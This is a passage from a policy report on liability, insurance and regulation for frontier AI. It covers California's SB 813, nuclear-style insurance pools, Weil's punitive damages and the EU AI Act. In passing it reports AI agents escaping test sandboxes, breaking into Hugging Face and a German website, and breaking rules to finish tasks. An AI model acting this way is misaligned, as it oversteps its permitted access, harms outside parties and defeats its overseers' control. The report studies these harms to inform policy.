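| Rebuttable presumption | SB 813 as amended in spring 2025 | Failure to take reasonable care, with evidence that overcomes the presumption | Good chance if it can obtain the developer's records |
| Immunity with exceptions | Ball's proposal | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Uncertain |
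| Near-total immunity | SB 813 as of March 2025 | Intentional misconduct | The hospital loses |

The enacted version changes little. The developer can tell the jury that it passed an audit, and the hospital can respond that the audit took place before anyone found the prompt. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards.

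A presumption of reasonable care adds less protection than it seems to, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Under the 2025 wording, the hospital could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The researcher's warning and the two-month delay would probably be enough. The presumption would matter more if the hospital knew only that a certified model had helped the criminal. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let some victims reach a jury without direct evidence of carelessness, and a presumption of care could cancel that advantage. A legislature could also make the presumption harder to rebut, for example by requiring unusually clear proof.

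Under the immunity in Ball's plan, the hospital would have to show that the delay was an extreme departure from reasonable care, and a jury might see it as ordinary carelessness. Immunity would also defeat a strict liability claim, which a presumption of reasonable care would not.

Weaker protection leaves victims with more power but gives developers less reason to join. Ball would accept a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims, though he expected some companies would then stay out. SB 813 as enacted gives developers almost no legal incentive to join, and a voluntary audit might hurt a developer if the auditor found problems that a plaintiff could later use. A company might still want an audit to win customers' trust.

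### Leniency among private auditors

When developers choose which private body regulates them, those bodies have a reason to be lenient. The Senate committee warned of a race to the bottom, and noted that a body that certified a dangerous product would lose only its official status, however bad its conduct.

There is good evidence that auditors can become lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. SB 813 adopts only a small part of this remedy.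 It bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still choose its auditor and switch to another the next year. Assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that Ball is counting on.

His main safeguard is the commission's power to punish all of a lax body's clients together. If one developer's badly supervised model causes a disaster, a careful competitor that uses the same body also loses its protection from lawsuits, so both have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency.

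In the base example, a $40 million precaution cuts the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Suppose a lenient body doesn't require it, and the commission revokes that body's licence only after a disaster. A developer that chooses the lenient body saves $40 million and raises its chance of losing protection by 0.1 percentage points. The strict body would be the better choice only if the protection were worth at least $40 billion. If the commission's routine audits instead had a 10% chance of exposing the lenient body, protection worth $400 million would be enough. The threat of revocation therefore depends on a capable public inspector, but Ball argues for private bodies partly on the grounds that government can't keep up.

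Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, protection depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury occurred, so a later revocation wouldn't have helped the people whose injuries had prompted it. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifying body's licence. If that body had certified most of the industry, revocation would expose careful and careless companies alike to lawsuits.

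Ball also expects certifying bodies to compete on quality, because banks and other regulated customers will want a certificate they can rely on. This competition should help prevent harm to the customers themselves. A bank will pay for proof that an agent won't leak its data, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a criminal attack a hospital. Because the immunity would bar claims over misuse, it would mainly remove legal pressure to prevent the harms that customers have the least reason to guard against.

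### The standard as a ceiling

The committee's other main worry was that a certified company would do just enough to stay certified. It contrasted SB 1047, which would have set a minimum level of safety, with SB 813, whose immunity would have turned the standard into a maximum. In Shavell's 1983 model, liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the regulator's minimum. Full immunity removes that incentive. If a certified developer finds a new $5 million safeguard that would prevent $50 million of expected harm from misuse, liability gives it no reason to adopt the safeguard until its private certifier requires it.

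Immunity might make developers more willing to study their models' dangers. Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage such research, and a developer has less to fear from its findings if victims can't sue it over misuse. But the exceptions to immunity could discourage research too. The committee predicted that businesses would avoid examining certified models closely, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. Ball's exception for recklessness could have a similar effect, unless the private body ordered the studies.

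### Choosing a standard before anyone knows what is safe

An audit certificate is only as reliable as the standard behind it. Industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These groups had an interest in delaying audits, but the committee also concluded that the missing framework was the main obstacle. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill's voluntary approach but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

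Ball replies that uncertainty is the reason to license several bodies. They can try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI, and legislators can later compare how many injuries and how much damage developers under each body have caused. For common harms such as fraud, legislators could soon learn which methods work, but the comparison would be almost useless for catastrophes. If one standard allowed a 0.1% chance of disaster per model and another allowed 0.2%, regulators would expect one disaster per thousand models under the first and two under the second, which is too few to tell the standards apart.

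This difficulty is a reason to prefer weaker protection, but not to prefer lawsuits in general, because juries would know no more than the private bodies about which tests work. If the standard proves inadequate, victims bear the loss under full immunity, but under an evidence-only rule a court can still find that the developer should have done more. Ball's optional damage threshold would also help by ending the immunity for the largest harms, where a bad standard would hurt the public most.

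## Nuclear power and insurance: making liability cover very large harms

Letting victims sue over the largest harms achieves little if the developer can't pay them. In the base example, a $40 million precaution halves the 0.2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, preventing $100 million in expected harm. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and its assets and insurance total $20 billion. Victims can't collect more than that, so halving the risk saves the developer only $20 million in expected damages (0.1% of $20 billion). This is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it, even if every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer's assets and insurance totaled at least $40 billion.

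Negligence works a little better here because a careful developer owes nothing. Taking the precaution would save the developer all $40 million in expected damages, so it would break even. A developer with $15 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have. Many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But that valuation depends on future profits, and investors might not expect much profit if the company's model had just caused a disaster.

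The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The company sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in the figure being large.

The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory. If the developer had to buy cover for the whole $100 billion, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer would then take the precaution to save on premiums. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would mostly protect the developer's victims. Some evidence from other industries suggests that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who found that small oil and gas producers in Texas polluted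 less after the state began requiring insurance.

But no insurer sells $100 billion of cover. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would provide at most about $20 billion to one company. If the developer in the example added that to $20 billion of its own, it would only just break even on the precaution.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price utilities could pay, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The act combines ordinary insurance with a pool that all reactor operators pay into after a serious accident.

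The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sets out the current amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Layer | Amount for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million | The insurers of the site where the accident happened |
| Industry pool | About $15 billion: $158 million for each of 95 reactors | Every operator, after the accident |
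| Surcharge | Up to about $750 million: 5% more for each reactor | Every operator, if the pool is too small |
| Anything above that | No fixed amount | Congress decides whether to provide more |

The act caps the industry's liability at the total of the three layers, about $16.3 billion according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The cap could be far too low. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would reach about 7.9 trillion yen, roughly $70 billion at the time.

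The act also channels claims to the operator's cover. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims can sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay on the manufacturer's behalf. Victims don't have to work out which of a dozen suppliers could afford to compensate them, and insurers don't have to set aside money for the same accident under a dozen separate policies. After an accident that the NRC classes as extraordinary, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

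Only the first layer of coverage has ever been used. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. By the time the last case ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available in 1979. This is good evidence that the system can compensate people quickly after a moderate accident, but no evidence of how well the pool would work in a disaster.

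The pool is also better at compensating victims than at making operators careful. An operator with one reactor owes up to $166 million after a disaster, whether at its own plant or another. If it halved a 0.2% chance of disaster at its own plant, its expected payments to the pool would fall by only about $166,000. American Nuclear Insurers, the group that provides the private cover, adds some pressure by employing nuclear engineers, inspecting plants and adjusting its prices to what they find. But the average premium for a site was only about $1.5 million in 2025, so even a generous discount is small compared with the cost of running a reactor. Operators have a stronger financial reason to avoid accidents, which is that they can lose a very expensive plant.

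No company can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. The Price-Anderson Act, as published by OpenJurist, makes insurance part of this system by requiring the commission to make its licensees carry private cover and join the pool. The NRC expected to recover about $819 million in the 2026 financial year through licensing, inspection and annual fees, although some of this comes from other users of nuclear material. The Act therefore shows that a legislature can add liability and insurance to a strict licensing system, but it is no evidence that they could keep a dangerous industry safe without a regulator.

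Copying the act for AI would also be difficult for other reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. Allen replies that reactors are few, are in known places and have one regulator, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model. A single fault could injure all their customers at once, and it would be hard to certify when scattered losses had become one disaster. Allen's objection applies less to accidents inside a laboratory. If an agent escapes during a test and attacks outside networks, the source is one company, and investigators can at least try to trace the damage back to it.

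### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, charging safer ones less, leaving part of each loss uninsured and refusing to cover anyone who ignores basic precautions. American car insurers also paid for crash-test research and lobbied the government to require airbags.

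Whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard varies widely between industries. Insurers can also reduce what they pay by helping customers avoid liability, which does not help victims. Trout notes that cybersecurity insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information after an attack. The same practice in AI would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan identified, that lawsuits discourage developers from studying and disclosing their models' dangers.

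Trout compared several industries to work out when insurers reduce harm, and then applied the results to frontier AI. The conditions hold only in part:

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Companies have too little reason of their own to prevent the harm | Yes, for rare disasters that injure strangers |
| There are few policyholders, and they understand their own risks | Yes |
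| The insurer specialises in the industry, or the industry owns it | Only if somebody creates such an insurer |
| One insurer gains the benefit of the safety work it pays for | Only if it has little or no competition |
| The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without proof of fault | No |
| Insurers can model the losses | Barely |
| The harm is accidental | Often, but criminals may also misuse a model |

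Trout expected companies' inability to pay damages to be the industry's main problem, but concluded that other pressures mattered more. Companies racing for market share neglect research into rare disasters because it wins them few customers and rivals can use the results for free. Their founders may also be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but it points to a limit of the base example, which assumes that managers respond only to expected damages.

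An insurer's incentive to improve safety depends on the liability rule. In negligence cases, courts consider industry custom when deciding whether a developer took enough care. An insurer that covers every developer therefore has a reason to bring the worst of them up to the usual standard, but research that raised the standard could make all its customers easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whatever the industry's custom is, so it benefits from better safety methods. Trout doesn't settle which rule AI law should adopt, but the argument supports combining compulsory insurance with strict liability.

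### Insurers' retreat from AI

For now, most of the insurance industry is trying to cover less AI risk. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for permission in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to Allen. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reported that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those seeking exclusions from general liability cover, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the furniture retailer whose agent broke into a supplier's network could lose its cover once the supplier alleged that an agent was involved.

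Specialist insurers have started to sell explicit AI cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover. In the base example, an extra $300 million of cover would increase the developer's benefit from the precaution by $300,000.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance didn't cover the full amount. The shortage of cover for disasters is less surprising given that a copyright settlement is far smaller and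 easier to foresee than a disabled power grid.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can help a company set money aside and buy cover from outside insurers. But unless an outsider takes on some of the risk, the money available to victims still comes from the same company, and nobody independent has a reason to inspect its models.

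Insurers are understandably cautious. They can afford to pay a large claim from one customer because most of the others don't claim at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also can't examine the most advanced models if developers restrict access to them. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges cover for insurers, concluded that insurers were having to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

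Allen worries that businesses will treat a lack of insurance almost like a ban on AI. To prevent this, he wants better standards for judging AI risks and a federal backstop like the one Congress created for terrorism in 2002, under which the government covers part of the largest losses. A backstop would probably persuade insurers to offer more cover and help victims. But if developers got it for free, taxpayers would bear losses that developers already have too little reason to prevent. Trout argues that the government could avoid this by charging each company a premium that reflects its risk, though officials would then face the same pricing problem as insurers.

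### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout proposes requiring insurance only from the few companies at the frontier, and only for named kinds of catastrophe. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The policy could not include the usual exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could not meet the requirement through a captive insurer that covered nobody else.

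Trout thinks a broader mandate would achieve less. If thousands of AI businesses each needed $100 million of general cover, insurers would give each one little attention, exclude the worst disasters where they could, and wait for claims to show which customers were dangerous. Waiting for claims is sensible for minor chatbot errors, but not for harms as severe as those from biological weapons.

The market would probably not provide the $2 billion by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At 8%, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. In the base example, the expected payout on that cover is $600,000. Insurers that charge 40 times as much either think a disaster is far more likely than 0.2% or are charging extra because they don't know how likely it is.

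Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The government would also threaten to make insurance companies create a joint insurer if the developers refused. Nuclear operators already have a mutual that covers the cost of cleaning up their own sites. An AI mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the models better than any outside insurer. Its members would also share its losses, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

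The plan's weakness is that $2 billion is only 2% of the harm in the base example. Halving the risk of the disaster would save the mutual only $2 million in expected claims, which wouldn't by itself justify requiring a $40 million precaution. But one developer's disaster could also frighten away its rivals' customers and lead to much harsher laws, just as Three Mile Island harmed the whole nuclear industry. A mutual run by all the developers might take into account the losses to rivals that a developer acting alone ignores. The precaution would be worth requiring if a disaster cost the members another $38 billion in lost business, which is less than 4% of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026.

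The mandate might work, but mainly because it would give one body the power to set conditions for the whole industry. A developer that couldn't get cover couldn't legally operate, so the mutual would act much like a licensing authority run by the companies it supervises. Those companies might use it to keep out a new competitor, or agree to demand very little of one another, especially if they all wanted to release their next models quickly. Trout acknowledges that private regulation could crowd out public regulation, but thinks the two can also support each other.

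No mandate can cover the risk of human extinction. Insurance against it would be useless, and Trout accepts that commercial insurers can't provide it. He hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That seems reasonable for better containment and monitoring, since many disasters would begin with a model escaping control. It is less convincing for a danger that appears only in models far more capable than today's.

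### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes another way to charge developers for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He argues that courts should impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, because the purpose would be to make developers take into account the uninsurable part of the risk they create.

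Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a $10 billion accident, which the developer could pay for, and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. To keep the numbers simple, assume that victims of the catastrophe would collect nothing. The expected loss that no lawsuit could recover is then $100 million (0.1% of $100 billion). The developer has a 10% chance of causing the smaller accident, so punitive damages of $1 billion after that accident would add $100 million to its expected costs:

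0.1% × $100 billion ÷ 10% = $1 billion.

After the smaller accident, the developer would pay $10 billion to compensate the victims and $1 billion in punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, or $11 billion in total. If it could pay $20 billion towards a catastrophe, only $80 billion of the harm would be uncollectable, and the punitive damages would fall to $800 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore reduce the punitive damages a court needed to impose.

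An important advantage of the proposal over waiting for the catastrophe is that the developer can afford to pay and its victims are alive to sue. The main difficulty is that the award depends on uncertain probabilities. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another put it at 1%, the right award would be $100 million by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. The court would also have to estimate how likely the smaller accident had been, just after seeing it happen. If the jury decided that its chance had been 20% instead of 10%, the punitive award would halve.

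This is awkward for Weil's broader argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), which defends liability partly because it works even when people disagree about the danger. He argues that regulators have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, whereas courts can wait for real injuries and award damages for them. That is true of ordinary compensation, but these punitive damages would require a court to quantify a catastrophe that never occurred, which is exactly what experts disagree about. A specialist agency could make the estimate before the accident and apply it to every developer, instead of leaving each jury to make its own.

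Courts would also have to calculate the award from each developer's precautions. Suppose a developer found a way to halve the chance of the catastrophe without making the smaller accident less likely. It would benefit only if the court recognised this and reduced the punitive damages to $500 million. Courts would therefore have to do much of the work that strict liability normally spares them.

A rough award might still be better than none, because without one the developer can ignore the uncollectable loss. In the example, an award of half the correct size would make the developer count $50 million of the missing $100 million. But the method depends on smaller accidents that resemble the catastrophe. If a model caused no such accidents before the catastrophe, no court would have had a chance to impose punitive damages.

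The Constitution is the other obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In the example, Weil's $1 billion award is well within that limit because it is a tenth of the $10 billion in compensation. But if the smaller accident had done only $10 million of damage, the award should still be $1 billion, since the uncollectable loss and the chance of the accident would be unchanged. That is 100 times the compensation. The limit would prevent large awards after near misses and accidents that do little damage, even though these may be the best early warnings of a disaster. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which did little reported damage, could be one of these cases.

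The Supreme Court allows judges to consider harm that could have occurred, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. A developer would argue that Weil's award does something similar, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't part of the lawsuit. Weil's supporters could answer that the award charges the developer for creating a risk and doesn't punish it for injuring others. It is uncertain which side would win. A developer that had been careful would have another good argument, because the Court treats the blameworthiness of the conduct as the most important test of a punitive award.

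A state legislature could remove some of these difficulties by abolishing the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages in frontier AI cases and telling courts how to estimate the risk, but it couldn't change the constitutional limits. It would also have to decide whether insurers may pay the award. California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages. That preserves the developer's incentive to prevent harm, but a company that had just paid $10 billion to its victims might be unable to pay the other $1 billion in punitive damages.

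## The European Union: a regulator and standards without an AI liability law

Weil would have juries estimate the chance of catastrophes that never happened, but the European Union leaves that kind of judgement mainly to a regulator. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the developers of the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those duties and has had the power to fine developers since August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a liability law for AI but withdrew it in 2025. A general law on defective products, which expressly covers software, applies from December 9, 2026, but it does not cover most of the losses a business would suffer from an AI accident.

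### Duties for the largest models

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The Commission can also designate a similarly capable model that was trained with less computing power, which partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models.

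The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Act does not prescribe particular tests. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

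Signing the Code is voluntary. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This resembles the closely supervised principles that Schuett and colleagues recommended.

European developers write their own frameworks, as developers do in California. But California can only punish a large developer for breaking its promises, while the AI Office can decide that the promises were too weak. If a lab promised only a weekend of safety tests, the office could find that this was too short to assess the risks and act before anyone was hurt. The Act still stops short of licensing, because the lab would not need permission to release its model.

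### The AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Negligence therefore still matters, but the Commission judges it and no victim has to sue.

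For Alphabet, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's maximum for one violation. If the developer in the base example had annual revenue of $20 billion, its maximum fine would be $600 million, so skipping the $40 million precaution would save money only if the chance of paying that fine was below one in 15. The office could impose the fine before any accident happened. But it might impose a much smaller one, fail to notice the missing precaution, or decide that the Act didn't require it.

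Noticing it would take expert staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even if each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $11 million. In the base example, checking one precaution at one company would be worth up to $60 million, so the unit looks far too small for its task.

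The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, citing an MLex report, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients of the requests.

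In September the Commission was also investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins and that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

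On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine. After four months, this is weak evidence of how strict the office will be. The Commission can itself fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, which gives the office an advantage over California's attorney general, who complains about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas.

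### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this report but might not require one in future cases.

The difficulty begins with the phrase "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

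- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

The break-in does not clearly fit any of these results. Nobody has reported an injury. A site for sharing AI models may not be critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. If the agents had read personal data, the Commission could argue that this infringed a fundamental right, because the EU treats data protection as one. Otherwise the answer might depend on whether tampering with files on a server is serious harm to property. Hugging Face would face much the same question in an American negligence case.

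The Code of Practice is clearer because it mentions cyberattacks and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI had signed the Code, but a developer that hadn't could argue that only the Act's narrower definition applied to it. If an agent escaped its sandbox but was stopped before it entered another company's network, the incident would probably not meet that definition, though the AI Office could learn a great deal from it.

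It is also uncertain whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act applied to the summer's incidents, Stanciuc reported, because both happened during testing.

The Commission has a good reply, because the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duties began only at release. The exemption is also harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model OpenAI tested with it. But if a court read the exemption broadly, a company could keep its most dangerous model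 in-house and have no duties to the AI Office for it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly covering internal use.

A regulator can fill some of these gaps by publishing guidance, without waiting for a lawsuit, and can also make reporting less risky. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reduce the reluctance to disclose incidents that worries Ramakrishnan. However, the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information in the reports, so a victim who doesn't know who attacked it may learn nothing from them.

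### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Even a multibillion-euro fine would not compensate Hugging Face, because the money would go to the EU. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, has made this point about fines in general, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

The Commission had planned a separate law for victims. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have left the duty of care to existing EU and national law but made it easier to prove a breach and its effects. If a victim had a plausible claim over a high-risk AI system, a court could have ordered the company behind it to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if the company refused.

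The directive would also have made causation easier to prove. A victim would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have affected what the system did, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the harm. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant disproved it.

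This could have decided the base example, where the missing precaution had a 50% chance of preventing the accident, just short of the usual standard of proof. Under the directive, that chance would probably have counted as "reasonably likely", and the developer could not have rebutted the presumption with those odds alone. A careless developer would then expect to pay $200 million instead of possibly nothing.

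Victims of frontier models would have received uneven help. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines mostly by their use, such as screening job applicants. An agent that escaped from a hacking test would probably not have qualified. The presumption of causation would also have covered other systems, but only when a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

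The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing a lack of agreement (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It formally withdrew the proposal on October 6 (EESC, *Artificial intelligence liability directive*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments negotiate EU laws. Supporters of the directive blamed the technology industry for pushing for simpler regulation (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

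Both explanations may be right, since lobbying by companies can make governments reluctant. But Parliament was divided too. Three political groups, including the centre-right, rejected the proposal in the internal market committee. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

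### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

Some of the same ideas survived in the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It defines software as a product, while American courts are still deciding whether software is one. Liability is strict, but a victim must still prove a defect, damage and causation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

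A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

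The directive also makes developers easier to hold liable than American law does. If a developer is based outside the EU, the victim can sue its EU importer or authorised representative. No contract or national law can cap what the victim recovers.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Its preamble says that purely financial loss is not enough by itself. Applied to cases like the earlier American ones, it would have these results:

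| Loss | Could the victim recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A teenager dies after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if a defect caused the death |
| A worm ruins a laptop its owner uses for both work and games | Yes, if a defect in the model caused the damage |
| A thief uses a model to empty a woman's bank account | No: the loss is purely financial |
| Malware destroys a hospital's equipment | No: the hospital uses it only for work |
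| A patient is injured when that equipment fails | Yes, if a defect in the model caused the injury |
| An agent corrupts a wholesaler's order database | No: the victim is a company, and the data is for work |

Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because it is a company. Even an individual might fail in a similar case, since a developer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service. Models released before December 9, 2026 stay under the old 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. The new directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers will probably argue about which open-weight models qualify.

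A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough to discover the defect, although countries may remove this defence. A lab that knows its agents sometimes break rules to finish a task cannot use the defence, even if it has no reliable way to fix the problem. The directive therefore partly answers Weil's objection that negligence law excuses developers when nobody knows of a better precaution. The lab would have a better chance of arguing that nobody was entitled to expect more from the product, though a warning in the small print might not persuade a court.

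### Renewed calls for a liability law

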